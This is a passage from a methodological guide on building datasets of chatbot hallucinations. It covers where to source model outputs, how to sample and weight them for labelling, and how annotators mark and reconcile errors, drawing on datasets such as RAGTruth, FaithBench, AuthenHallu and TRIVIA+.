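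Under Microsoft's privacy rules for the project, software removed personal details before the analysis, the data stayed on secure systems, and each published figure combined more than 200 users. Microsoft can't release the conversations, so Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat to give other researchers something to inspect.

Some methods prevent even the company's own analysts from reading conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, has a model summarize conversations and group similar ones, and analysts read descriptions of the groups. These descriptions can still leak personal details, a risk that *CanaryBench* (2026) tests for. They are also of limited use for finding hallucinations. A description might show that many people ask about drug doses, which would help a builder decide where to look, but an annotator needs the exact words of the answer to tell whether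 the dose is right.

So a person eventually has to read private conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting psychological risks in chatbot replies, notes that this may be undesirable or infeasible. It proposes checking a detector on synthetic data and outside collections of real conversations instead, but warns that the detector's probabilities may not be accurate on the company's own traffic. For hallucinations, the synthetic data would bring back all the difficulties of injected errors.

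Outsiders can't check most of this because they can't draw a second sample, relabel the answers, or find out what the excluded conversations were like. A company could solve part of the problem by publishing a labeled sample, but its users would have to agree to the release.

### Asking users directly

A small organization that runs its own chatbot can ask for permission before anyone uses it. *EduWild* (2026) describes 1,726 conversations with chatbots that teachers in higher education built during an online course between February 2025 and July 2026. Teachers and users gave informed consent before using the platform, and users needed no account, so their conversations carry no user identifiers. Only 900 conversations came from the chatbots' intended users. The rest came from the teachers who had built the chatbots and from other teachers on the course, who were mostly testing and exploring.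 Any new product is likely to have a similar share of test traffic in its logs, and dataset builders should separate it before sampling.

Researchers can also ask a chatbot's users to donate their conversations. European data-protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users who exported and donated their chat histories. The histories contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and each reply is labelled with the model that wrote it. The researchers paid each participant $5 for the conversations, or $1,500 in total, plus smaller sums for a survey and other files.

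Donated histories have an important advantage over WildChat. Most donors had their conversations before they knew a researcher would read them, so they had no reason to behave differently. They also had longer conversations than even WildChat's most active users, with 6.0 turns per conversation against 2.6. Their most common topics were health and finance, where errors can be harmful.

But the participants had to have at least 100 conversations each, which ruled out casual users. Karnam and colleagues also promised not to share the data and to delete it within three years of finishing the project. A team working on these terms could measure how often ChatGPT misled the donors, but it could not release the examples. A team that wants to publish examples has to ask donors for permission at the outset, and presumably fewer people will agree.

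### New runs on ordinary tasks

Logs are a poor basis for comparing models, because users choose which model to ask. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that whatever leads a person to pick a model can also affect how its answer is judged. If people save their hardest questions for the strongest model, that model will look worse than it is. Chatbot Arena, the part of the LMSYS website that showed visitors two anonymous models, chose them at random. But LMSYS-Chat-1M mixes these conversations with others and doesn't record which ones came from the Arena.

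Running every model on the same inputs removes this bias. RAGTruth does this for questions and passages, and FaithBench (Bao et al.) does it for summarization. FaithBench starts from summaries that the company Vectara had collected for its public ranking of models. It keeps ten models from eight families, so each of the 66 passages in the final dataset has ten summaries. If one model gets a passage wrong and the other nine get it right, the passage alone can't explain the error.

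The errors in such a dataset depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose. Half of FaithBench's passages have between 106 and 380 words, so the dataset can't show what happens when a model summarizes a long report. Vectara's collection also includes some passages written to trick models, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Confusing the two is an elicited error, while a mistake in summarizing an ordinary news story is a natural one. A builder who borrows inputs from an older dataset should find out why its authors chose them.

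Researchers who want real questions and current models can take conversations from a log and generate new replies with a current model. OpenAI did this with WildChat: it took a representative sample of conversations and had a newer model rewrite the final reply in each. The earlier replies still come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the new model may repeat their mistakes. Keeping only the opening message avoids this but gives up longer conversations. Many of the questions also date from 2023, so an annotator has to decide whether "the latest iPhone" means the latest then or now.

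Researchers who write their own questions for new runs face few privacy problems, but they still need the right to republish any source documents and should check the model provider's terms. A model reached through an API may lack the search tools, hidden instructions and memory of earlier chats that come with a consumer product such as ChatGPT, so its errors, though real, may differ from those the product's users see.

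### Records of errors that caused trouble

The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. The labels are unusually strong because a court has looked at each matter. But a case gets into the database only if somebody submitted the material, somebody else noticed, and a court then wrote about it. The prompt is usually missing, and the model's name often is too.

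False references in scientific papers are a similar resource. Kim and colleagues report that the company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53 of them (1.1%). We can't calculate a hallucination rate from this because nobody knows how many references models wrote for these authors, including the false ones that the authors caught and deleted.

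No collection of incidents records how many outputs the errors came from, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. It proves that an error occurred and may show its consequences. Most collections also lack correct answers, so they can be used to test whether a detector catches known errors but not how often it raises false alarms. HALLMARK includes valid references, mostly from the computer-science database DBLP. A supplement adds 341 citations written by ChatGPT, which Walters and Wilder checked by hand for a 2023 study and found to be valid in 172 cases and invalid in 169.

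An incident can also supply a prompt for a new run. For *HALO*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2023) gathered 40 prompts that had reportedly made a model hallucinate, from nine sources including Reddit and *The New York Times*. They noted where and when they found each prompt, then ran all 40 on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude in October 2023 and again in March 2024. Claude hallucinated on 16 prompts in each run, and ChatGPT on 16 in one run and 17 in the other. In each run, most of the prompts did not cause an error in these two models, even though they had been picked for causing one. Because the prompts were picked this way, Claude's 40% rate does not measure how often it hallucinates in ordinary use, and the errors in the new runs are elicited.

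Bard hallucinated on 25 prompts in one run and 22 in the other. The paper's text gives the higher figure for October and describes an improvement by March, but its table reverses the dates, so the totals don't show whether Bard got better or worse.

### Matching the source to the purpose

New runs are the best starting point for most builders because they are cheap, cover current models and let the builder record every detail of how an answer was produced. The other sources are better for particular purposes.

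| Source | Use it for | Don't use it for | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat logs | Real questions and natural errors in conversation | Typical use; ranking models | Text and labels, if the licence allows |
| A company's own traffic | Errors that its users meet now | A dataset for outsiders to check | Usually totals only |
| Donated chat histories | Private use of current products | Casual users, if donors must be active | Whatever donors agreed to |
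| Logged questions with new answers | Testing detectors on current models | Questions about recent events | Text and labels, if the licence allows |
| New runs on chosen tasks | Comparing models; errors against known documents | How often users meet errors | Usually everything |
| Incident records | Examples with known consequences; prompts to try again | Any error rate; false alarms | Public documents, often without the prompt |

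Whatever the source, the builder should save the following with each answer. Most of it is easy to store when the model runs and very hard to reconstruct later.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the answer | A provider can change a model without changing its name |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | It may forbid outside knowledge, which affects what counts as an error |
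| The conversation up to that point | The model may be repeating an earlier mistake |
| Tools available, and what they returned | A false statement may come from a search result |
| Full text of retrieved documents | The label depends on what the model was given, and web pages change |
| Sampling settings | They control how much answers vary between runs |
| Source, licence and terms of consent | They determine what the builder may publish |

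The collection date matters even over a few months. Kim and colleagues collected answers from commercial models in May and September 2026 and warn that changes in the models between those dates can affect comparisons. The main sampling settings are temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and top-p, which limits the choice to more likely words.

Existing logs have only part of this information. According to *RAW* (2026), WildChat gives the time, the exact model version and the sampling settings. LMSYS-Chat-1M gives the model's name but no date or settings, even though visitors to the website could change the temperature. ShareChat has model versions for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini but not for Perplexity or Claude. It also keeps the links that Perplexity and Grok cited, but those pages may have changed since the models read them.

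## Choosing which outputs to label

A team with 10,000 stored answers can seldom have people check them all. If it labels a random sample, it can estimate how often the model is wrong, but most of the labeled answers will be correct. It can instead enrich the sample by picking answers that look likely to be wrong, which finds more errors for the same amount of labeling. But the team can't estimate how common errors are from an enriched sample unless it knows each answer's chance of being picked.

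### Labeling 600 answers out of 10,000

Suppose an automatic screen, such as a judge model, flags 1,000 of the 10,000 answers. Errors appear in 40% of the flagged answers and 3% of the other 9,000. That makes 400 + 270 = 670 answers with errors, a true rate of 6.7%. The team doesn't know any of these rates yet, and it has money to label 600 answers.

A random sample of 600 answers would contain about 40 errors. If the team instead draws 300 at random from the flagged answers and 300 from the rest, it can expect 120 errors in the first group and 9 in the second, or 129 in all. The raw error rate in this sample is 129 / 600 = 21.5%, more than three times the true rate, because flagged answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the pool.

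Weighting corrects this. Each labeled answer from the flagged group stands for 1,000 / 300 = 3.33 answers in the pool, and each one from the other group stands for 9,000 / 300 = 30. The estimated rate is then

(120 × 3.33 + 9 × 30) / 10,000 = 670 / 10,000 = 6.7%

More generally, an answer that had probability πᵢ of entering the sample gets the weight *w*ᵢ = 1/πᵢ, and

estimated rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

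where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer contains an error and 0 if it doesn't.

The team also has to decide how to divide the 600 labels between the groups.

| Answers labeled | Errors found, on average | 95% interval around the 6.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 at random | 40 | ±2.0 points |
| 145 flagged, 455 others | 72 | ±1.6 points |
| 300 flagged, 300 others | 129 | ±1.8 points |
| 550 flagged, 50 others | 222 | ±4.3 points |
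| 600 flagged, no others | 240 | No estimate possible |

The 145/455 split gives the most precise estimate of the error rate. An even split finds many more errors and still estimates the rate slightly better than a random sample does. Shifting many more labels to the flagged group is a mistake, because 50 answers from the unflagged group contain only one or two errors on average and have a 22% chance of containing none. If they contain none, the team would conclude that the overall rate is about 4%.

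Labeling only flagged answers also leaves out the errors the screen misses, which in this example are 270 of the 670. If the team later tests the screen on those labels, the screen will appear to catch every error. On the evenly split sample, it appears to catch 120 of 129 errors, or 93%, but applying the weights brings this down to the true 60%. The same bias inflates, to some extent, the score of any detector that works like the screen.

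The weights make some estimates less precise, though. In the even split, nine errors represent all 270 that the screen missed. By a standard approximation, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², the 129 weighted errors are equivalent to about 48 randomly drawn ones for estimating what share of all errors a detector catches, which is only slightly better than the 40 in a random sample. Enrichment helps most when the team wants many examples to study or train on.

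### From a million conversations to 400

Ren and colleagues wanted AuthenHallu to be representative of real conversations but had to keep the labeling manageable, so they cut the LMSYS log down in three stages.

| Stage | What they removed | Dialogues left |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Languages other than English; dialogues with redacted names or other details; dialogues without exactly two exchanges; unsafe or toxic content; queries under 3 or over 156 words; duplicates and empty messages | About 48,000 |
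| Topics | Groups of queries mostly about stories or code | About 25,600 |
| Final selection | All but the most typical dialogues on each topic | 400 |

Most of these filters make labeling easier, but each one also narrows the population that the 31.4% hallucination rate describes. That population excludes single-question conversations and very long ones. The word limits are the 10th and 95th percentiles of query length, so they remove many ordinary short messages. The filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. For example, a request for instructions on making amphetamines passed the unsafe-content filter.

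For the second stage, Ren and colleagues used software that turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. They then applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts the lists into groups called clusters, which produced 45 clusters from the first queries and 20 from the second. GPT-4o named each cluster from its 25 most characteristic keywords, and the researchers dropped the clusters that were mainly about stories or code. This method is blunt because it also drops any factual question that lands in a programming cluster.

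That left 24 clusters of first queries, and each got a share of the 400 places in proportion to its size. A cluster with 2,062 dialogues got 32. Ren and colleagues chose the 32 nearest the cluster's center, which is the average of all its queries, rather than drawing them at random.

This selection method favors typical questions because dialogues at the edge of a cluster had no chance of being chosen. Models may answer typical questions more accurately because their training data contains many like them, in which case the 31.4% hallucination rate is too low for the 25,600 dialogues as a whole. Nobody has labeled the rest to check. Weighting can't correct for this, because the labeled sample contains no dialogues from the edges. Drawing 32 dialogues at random from the same cluster would have kept the same mix of topics for the same amount of labeling, and it would have supported an estimate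 for all 25,600.

The sample also inherits the log's mix of models. Vicuna-13B wrote the answers in 183 of the 400 dialogues and GPT-4 in five.

The topic clusters could also serve as a screen. The hallucination rate was 60% for math and number problems and 14% for casual conversation and greetings. A builder who needs more errors could take extra dialogues from the topics with high rates and weight the results afterward. Unlike a judge model, this screen ignores the answer, so it doesn't favor errors that judge models detect easily.

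### Errors that come in pairs

AuthenHallu's 251 hallucinated answers fall in 163 of its 400 two-answer dialogues. Both answers are hallucinated in 251 − 163 = 88 dialogues, and exactly one is in 75. If errors were independent, we would expect both answers to be hallucinated in about 39 dialogues. The same model wrote both answers, often on the same subject, and the second can build on a mistake in the first.

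With *p* = 251 / 800 = 0.314, the correlation between the two answers in a dialogue is

ρ = (share of dialogues with both wrong − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = (0.220 − 0.098) / 0.215 ≈ 0.56

This matters because the usual margin of error assumes 800 unrelated answers. On that assumption, the 95% interval is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 800) = ±3.2 points

When answers come in groups of *m*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which is 1.56 here. The interval widens by the square root of that factor, to ±4.0 points. The 800 answers estimate the rate about as precisely as 511 unrelated ones would. The wider interval is still calculated as if the dialogues were drawn at random, so it doesn't include any bias from picking the typical ones.

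The same formula, turned around, gives the number of answers to label for a margin of ±*d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *d*²

To measure an error rate like AuthenHallu's with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, a builder would need about 3,240 answers if they came in pairs from the same dialogue, but only about 2,070 if each came from a different dialogue. A builder who cares only about the rate should therefore label one answer per dialogue. This reduces the work by less than it reduces the number of answers, because an annotator who labels the second answer in a dialogue still has to read the first exchange.

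Answers are also related when several models respond to the same input, as in FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each passage. If the correlation between summaries of the same passage were 0.2 (a made-up figure), the 660 summaries would estimate an overall error rate only as precisely as about 236 unrelated ones.

### Questions that a weak model gets wrong

Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), by contrast, wanted *HaluEval-Wild* to contain real questions that make models fail, so they selected for such questions at every step.

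HaluEval-Wild started with about 100,000 ShareGPT conversations and searched ChatGPT's replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and "As an AI language model", which it treated as signs of a difficult question. This gave 4,270 queries. It added the same number of queries without such phrases and trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to tell the two groups apart, with 81.4% accuracy. The trained model then picked 8,067 queries from the whole collection.

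GPT-4 sorted these queries into five categories: requests for information the model can't have, complex reasoning, inappropriate content, requests for images or sound, and confused or mistaken questions. Two experts checked the sorting. The researchers then gave the queries to Alpaca, an early and weak chatbot, and discarded those it answered without hallucinating. They continued until they had 100 queries in each category, or 500 in all.

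In the published results, Alpaca hallucinates on 99.2% of the questions because the filter kept only questions that Alpaca failed. The filter did not predetermine the other models' rates, but they also apply only to questions that Alpaca failed. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo had the lowest rate of the nine models tested, at 18.64%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 35.47%.

The first step also selects for requests that ChatGPT declines, since "I'm sorry, but" usually signals a refusal, which may be the right response. As a result, a fifth of the set consists of requests for inappropriate content, and another fifth of requests for things a text-only model can't produce or receive. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers with the help of web searches and then compare each model's answer with the reference. An answer passed if it agreed with the reference or admitted that the model couldn't do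 the task, so an offensive answer could count as a hallucination even if it stated nothing false. GPT-4-Turbo may also have benefited because a closely related model wrote the references and judged the answers.

Filtering with one model can distort comparisons among the others. Zhu and colleagues filtered their questions with Alpaca, a model trained on another model's outputs, so they kept the questions that this kind of model tends to get wrong. That weakens their conclusion that such models, including Vicuna-13B, hallucinate more than their scores on chatbot tests would suggest. The evidence is also weak because Vicuna's hallucination rate was 61.6%, close to the 60.4% of the much larger Llama-2-Chat 70B.

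Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not reflect everyday use. The questions are still useful for stress-testing a new model, or as difficult prompts for collecting new answers to label.

### Answers that differ from the reference

The builders of TRIVIA+ used a screen that needs no judge model. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, they took questions with known answers and accompanying documents from five older datasets and put them to a large commercial model. They then compared the model's answers with the reference answers using ROUGE, which measures how many words two texts share. They kept the questions that scored below 0.1 and gave them to two smaller models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7b. An appendix instead describes comparing every model's answer with the reference, so it's unclear whether the smaller models' answers also had to pass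 the filter.

Low overlap with the reference answer is a weak sign of error. On a common version of the score, a correct 20-word sentence that contains a one-word reference answer gets 2/21, or 0.095, which is low enough to pass the filter. Annotators found hallucinations in only 18.4% of the commercial model's 1,006 answers, all of which had presumably passed. The rate was 41.2% for Gemma, 42.6% for Mixtral, and 35% overall.

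An imperfect screen like this is useful for testing a detector because it leaves plenty of sound answers that also look suspicious. The larger worry is that it excludes some errors. An answer that repeats the reference almost word for word but gets one digit wrong will have a high overlap score, so TRIVIA+ has no such cases from the commercial model. The paper acknowledges that such subtle errors may be underrepresented.

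To check whether the filter favored errors that are easy to detect, the builders split the dataset into answers with ROUGE scores below 0.01 and answers between 0.01 and 0.1, then compared three detectors on each part. The fine-tuned detector's AUROC was 0.775 on the lower part and 0.723 on the higher one. One version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.791 and 0.772, and another scored 0.722 on both. The builders concluded that the filter doesn't have this bias.

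The check can't support that conclusion because both parts lie below the cutoff of 0.1, so it doesn't show what happens above it. If anything, two of the three detectors did slightly worse where the overlap was higher. Labeling a few hundred randomly chosen answers from above the cutoff would have answered the question. If the builders had also recorded how many answers lay on each side, they could have estimated the error rate among the unfiltered answers.

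The mix of source datasets also affects the overall rate of 35%. DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, supplied 1,339 of the 3,224 answers, and half of those contained a hallucination. The rate for answers to questions about COVID-19 was 14.4%. Weighting the five sources equally would give an overall rate of 28.7%. Neither overall rate is correct for question answering in general, so a builder should publish the rate for each source and let readers weight the rates to match their own use.

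### Withholding the document

For PsiloQA, Rykov and colleagues made errors likely by withholding the Wikipedia passage that each question was based on, rather than selecting outputs that looked wrong. They chose the passages at random, had GPT-4o write three questions of varying difficulty for each, and collected answers from 24 models.

This approach is cheap. The researchers put the cost of GPT-4o's labeling at $535 for a dataset with 63,792 training items. They estimate that human span labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which is about a tenth the size, cost around $3,000.

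They also removed 6,575 items, some because the error markings were broken and others because the question was subjective or made no sense without the passage. They dropped answers in which the model declined to respond, too. Excluding these answers is reasonable for a dataset of marked errors, but it raises the apparent error rate because an answer like "I don't know" contains no false statement.

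No answer in PsiloQA comes from a model that was given the passage, so weighting can't correct for the withheld documents as it can for which answers a builder picked from a pool. Belikova and Rykov warn that such datasets overrepresent the failures their conditions cause and shouldn't be treated as unbiased samples of a task. PsiloQA is well suited to training a detector for questions that people ask without supplying a document. For a product that retrieves documents, a builder could run the same questions with the passage included and see which kinds of error remain.

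### Looking for complaints

Users often object when an answer is wrong, so their replies in chat logs are another clue to where the errors are. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to search public conversations for four kinds of negative feedback: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out a mistake and corrects it, points out a mistake without correcting it, or asks for clarification.

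Many complaints aren't about errors. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a requirement, and the first recipe may have been fine. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a second model judge whether each piece of feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. A person reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%. Even feedback that would apply to anyone can concern style or completeness, so annotators still have to check the output for false or unsupported statements.

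User complaints may help find errors that an automatic screen would miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers that users had criticized, once with the user's feedback and once without. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pick the better revision or declare a tie. It picked the fixed one in 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's.

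The evidence from real conversations is weak, however, because another automatic judge decided whether a problem had been fixed. On a sample of 63 real cases, its agreement with a human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers planted errors in sound answers and simulated the complaints, the kappa was 0.81. In that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed revision in 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 80.9% of Qwen's. The planted errors are therefore better evidence that a judge model can overlook a problem a user has pointed out, though the usual doubts about injected errors apply.

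Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for training models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and the LMSYS log and found that using the content of users' feedback improved models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. This disagreement matters less for a hallucination dataset because a person checks each case before labeling it, so a false complaint wastes the annotator's time but doesn't add a wrong label.

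OpenAI already tests its models on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on these prompts, individual claims by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than claims by GPT-5.2, and whole responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. The system cards for the next two models, *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.6*, both have a hallucination section titled "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

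The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that a test made up of an existing model's known failures should give any new model a small edge. Before release, the new model has no users to flag the questions that it gets wrong and the old one gets right. If two models were equally accurate but had different weaknesses, the newer one would therefore look better.

OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 produces disallowed content by having it rewrite the last reply in a broadly representative sample of recent conversations. A hallucination test on such a sample would not favor the new model, but annotators would have to read many more correct answers to find each error.

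Users can complain only about errors they notice, so complaints miss the false answers that users believe, which are arguably the errors that matter most. A builder can therefore treat conversations with complaints like the flagged group in the 10,000-answer example, and label a random share of them along with a random share of the conversations without complaints.

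## Labelling the errors

Once a builder has chosen the outputs, people must read them and mark the errors. Two careful readers will often mark different errors unless they follow the same written rules. The builder therefore has to decide what counts as evidence, how much text each label covers, which labels to offer, who does the labelling, and how to settle disagreements.

### What counts as evidence

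Answers written from documents are usually judged against those documents alone. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule in a detector for RAG answers. The paper gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The company's current documents should settle the question, because plans differ and change, and a model may have memorized the terms of another plan.

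The rule needs more detail before annotators can apply it. For example, they have to look up technical terms they don't know. The TRIVIA+ guidelines in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* allow annotators to use the internet to understand general terms, but not to confirm a claim about a specific person, date or event. In one example, an answer correctly calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article mentions him without that title, so annotators should choose "not mentioned". They also have to accept a statement they know to be wrong if the article supports it.

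When the model answered from memory, annotators have to check its statements against outside sources, and the builder should specify which ones they may use. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) introduces Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of such answers in 14 languages. Its annotators could consult any page of Wikipedia. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, object that single facts are hard to find in Wikipedia because its search engine is weak and its articles are long. In their experiment, some annotators used Google and others used GPT-4o with web search. The two groups did not differ significantly in speed or in how much text they marked. Google is therefore the safer choice, since GPT-4o could add errors of its own.

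The builder also has to set a reference date. In another TRIVIA+ example, an answer gives a share price for "today, August 08, 2024", but the article is dated August 1. The correct label is "contradicted", even though the price matches the article.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Yu and colleagues illustrate claim labels with an invented question, "What are the rules for the free trial?" The model has four sentences to work from:

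1. The promotional extension applies to the free-trial plan but not to paid plans.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one promotional extension of seven days.

The answer is one long sentence that splits into five claims. A claim is "entailed" if the evidence supports it and "baseless" if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it.

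| Claim | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Sentence 2 |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Sentence 2 |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Entailed | Sentence 3 |
| Verified new users can receive one seven-day extension of the trial | Entailed | Sentences 1, 2 and 4 |
| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | None |

One contradicted claim makes the whole answer contradicted. If no claim is contradicted, one baseless claim makes the answer baseless. This answer is therefore contradicted, although two of its five claims are right.

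In RT4CHART, a language model splits the answer into claims. The model gets only the answer, so the evidence can't influence how it words the claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, without pronouns that refer to other sentences, and has to keep every qualifier. Without the words "verified new", the fourth claim would no longer follow from the evidence. The same precautions apply when people split the answer.

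Even this small example has two debatable labels. Sentence 2 doesn't specify what new users are eligible for. If it refers only to the extension, the evidence doesn't show whether the trial itself requires verification, and the second claim is baseless rather than contradicted. According to sentence 4, users can *request* an extension, but the fourth claim is that they can *receive* one. Careful annotators could disagree on either label.

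Labelling whole sentences takes less preparation, because nobody has to write out claims or decide where a span begins. TRIVIA+ labels each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or supplementary, which is for remarks such as "this answer is based on the article". In one example, a sentence correctly places the Battle of Gettysburg near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, but also says that it caused over 50,000 casualties. The article gives no casualty figure, so the whole sentence is labelled "not mentioned".

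The answer then takes the strictest label of any of its sentences, as in RT4CHART. This rule makes long answers vulnerable to annotators' mistakes. If annotators wrongly flag 5% of sound sentences, and these mistakes are independent, a sound answer of ten sentences has a 40% chance of getting the wrong label.

### How RAGTruth's annotators worked

Niu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional vendor at $25 an hour to mark spans. They required good English and a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. Each page of the labeling software showed the source material and the answers of all six models. This saves time because the annotator reads the source only once, but an annotator who misreads it may get six labels wrong.

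The annotators labeled every span as either a conflict, which contradicts the source, or baseless information, which has no support in it. They also rated each span as evident or subtle, which makes four types in all.

| Type | Source | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of about 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
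| Subtle conflict | The law covers "immoral," "scandalous" or "disparaging" trademarks | The law covers "immoral, scandalous, or disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe calls for onions | It calls for cooked onions |

The line between evident and subtle is hard to draw. In another example of subtle baseless information, a customer praises a bar's "amazing happy hour" and the model adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Those invented hours seem at least as concrete as an invented delivery service, which counts as evident.

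Two annotators labeled each answer independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error in 91.8% of cases, and their agreement on error spans was 78.8%. Niu and colleagues don't explain how much two spans had to overlap to count as agreement, so the span figure is hard to compare with those for other datasets.

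Annotators could also add two tags to a span. One, "possibly true", marks unsupported details such as the name of a local official or a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. It applies to 29% of marked spans in question answering but only 8% in news summaries. Dropping these spans will therefore change the results much more for some tasks than for others.

The other tag is for fields with no value. In one RAGTruth task, models describe a restaurant or bar from a list of fields such as outdoor seating and Wi-Fi, some of which contain "null". This means the value is unknown, but models often treat it as "no" and write, for example, that a restaurant has no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues count this as baseless information, because elsewhere in the data a real "no" appears as "False" or "No".

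This decision greatly affects the comparison between models. GPT-4 has 354 marked spans in this task and GPT-3.5 has 384, so they look about equally unreliable. But 209 of GPT-4's spans come from null fields, against 69 of GPT-3.5's. Excluding those spans, GPT-4 has 145 and GPT-3.5 has 315. Because Niu and colleagues tagged the null-field spans, users can compare the models with or without them.

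### Additions that readers would accept

Bao and colleagues chose the passages for FaithBench by running five detectors and keeping 115 passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. A trial on 30 summaries showed that the annotators didn't know the vocabulary of European sports and some passages contradicted themselves. The researchers removed such passages, which left 80, and later dropped others that contained advertisements or image captions. The final dataset has 66 passages.

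Annotators chose among three labels for a suspicious span:

- *Unwanted*: the passage contradicts the statement, or the statement is an addition that is neither true nor a reasonable inference.
- *Benign*: the statement goes beyond the passage, but common knowledge or sensible reasoning supports it. For example, a passage gives the share of minority students at a university and says that its international students come from 90 nations, and the summary mentions a "diverse student body".
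- *Questionable*: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all. For example, a train that was 2 hours and 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late.

A model's rank depends on which labels are counted as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. Counting questionable and benign cases as well raised its rate to 84%, tied for seventh-lowest. About a fifth of its summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition.

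Even specialists find the benign category hard to apply. The annotators gave different labels to two inferences that most readers would make without noticing. One passage names the directors and writers of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and the annotators accepted a summary that called it one. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of February 22, 2020, and its summary calls them cases of "the disease". The annotators labeled this unwanted because the passage doesn't specify a disease.

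### Who should label

FaithBench's 11 annotators were graduate students and machine-learning engineers, most of whom specialized in detecting hallucinations. AuthenHallu used three unpaid volunteers with degrees in computer science or related fields, some of them members of the research team. But knowledge of the subject may matter more than expertise in language models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, where many of the questions were about history or art, annotators with a computing background marked significantly less text as wrong than the others, most of whom had studied the humanities.

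Software can help annotators check summaries against long passages. When a FaithBench annotator selected words in a summary, the labeling tool highlighted the sentences in the passage that were closest in meaning. Annotators also wrote a reason for each label and, where possible, linked the summary's words to the relevant words in the passage. These reasons and links make the labels easier for someone else to check.

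Careful labeling costs more than some published estimates suggest. Rykov and colleagues estimated $3,000 for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which would pay for 120 hours at $25 an hour. Two annotators each had to read 989 pages, so they would have had about 3.6 minutes per page. An average page contains about 960 words of passages and answers, and reading it once takes nearly that long, without comparing the answers with the passages. At ten minutes a page, the wages would be about $8,200.

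### Voting on disputed labels

The 18 annotators for TRIVIA+ had two rounds of training, but a single annotator was still right only about 77% of the time. The paper attributes this to the length of the articles. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

For the first third of the data, two annotators labeled each item. If they disagreed, two more labeled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did. This reserves most of the labeling effort for difficult items. But if the first two annotators make the same mistake, nobody else labels the item, and at an accuracy of 89%, about one in nine of the agreed labels is wrong.

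If annotators made their mistakes independently and had only two labels to choose from, two who agreed would be right 92% of the time. With more labels, they would be right more often, since they would rarely pick the same wrong one. The lower figure of 89% suggests that certain sentences mislead many people in the same way, and extra votes don't help much with those sentences.

Before labeling the other two thirds, the builders removed several weak annotators, whom they identified with the Dawid–Skene model. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published this method in 1979 for estimating how accurate several observers are when nobody knows the right answers. It works as follows:

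1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these answers to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake, such as choosing "not mentioned" when the answer is "contradicted".
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

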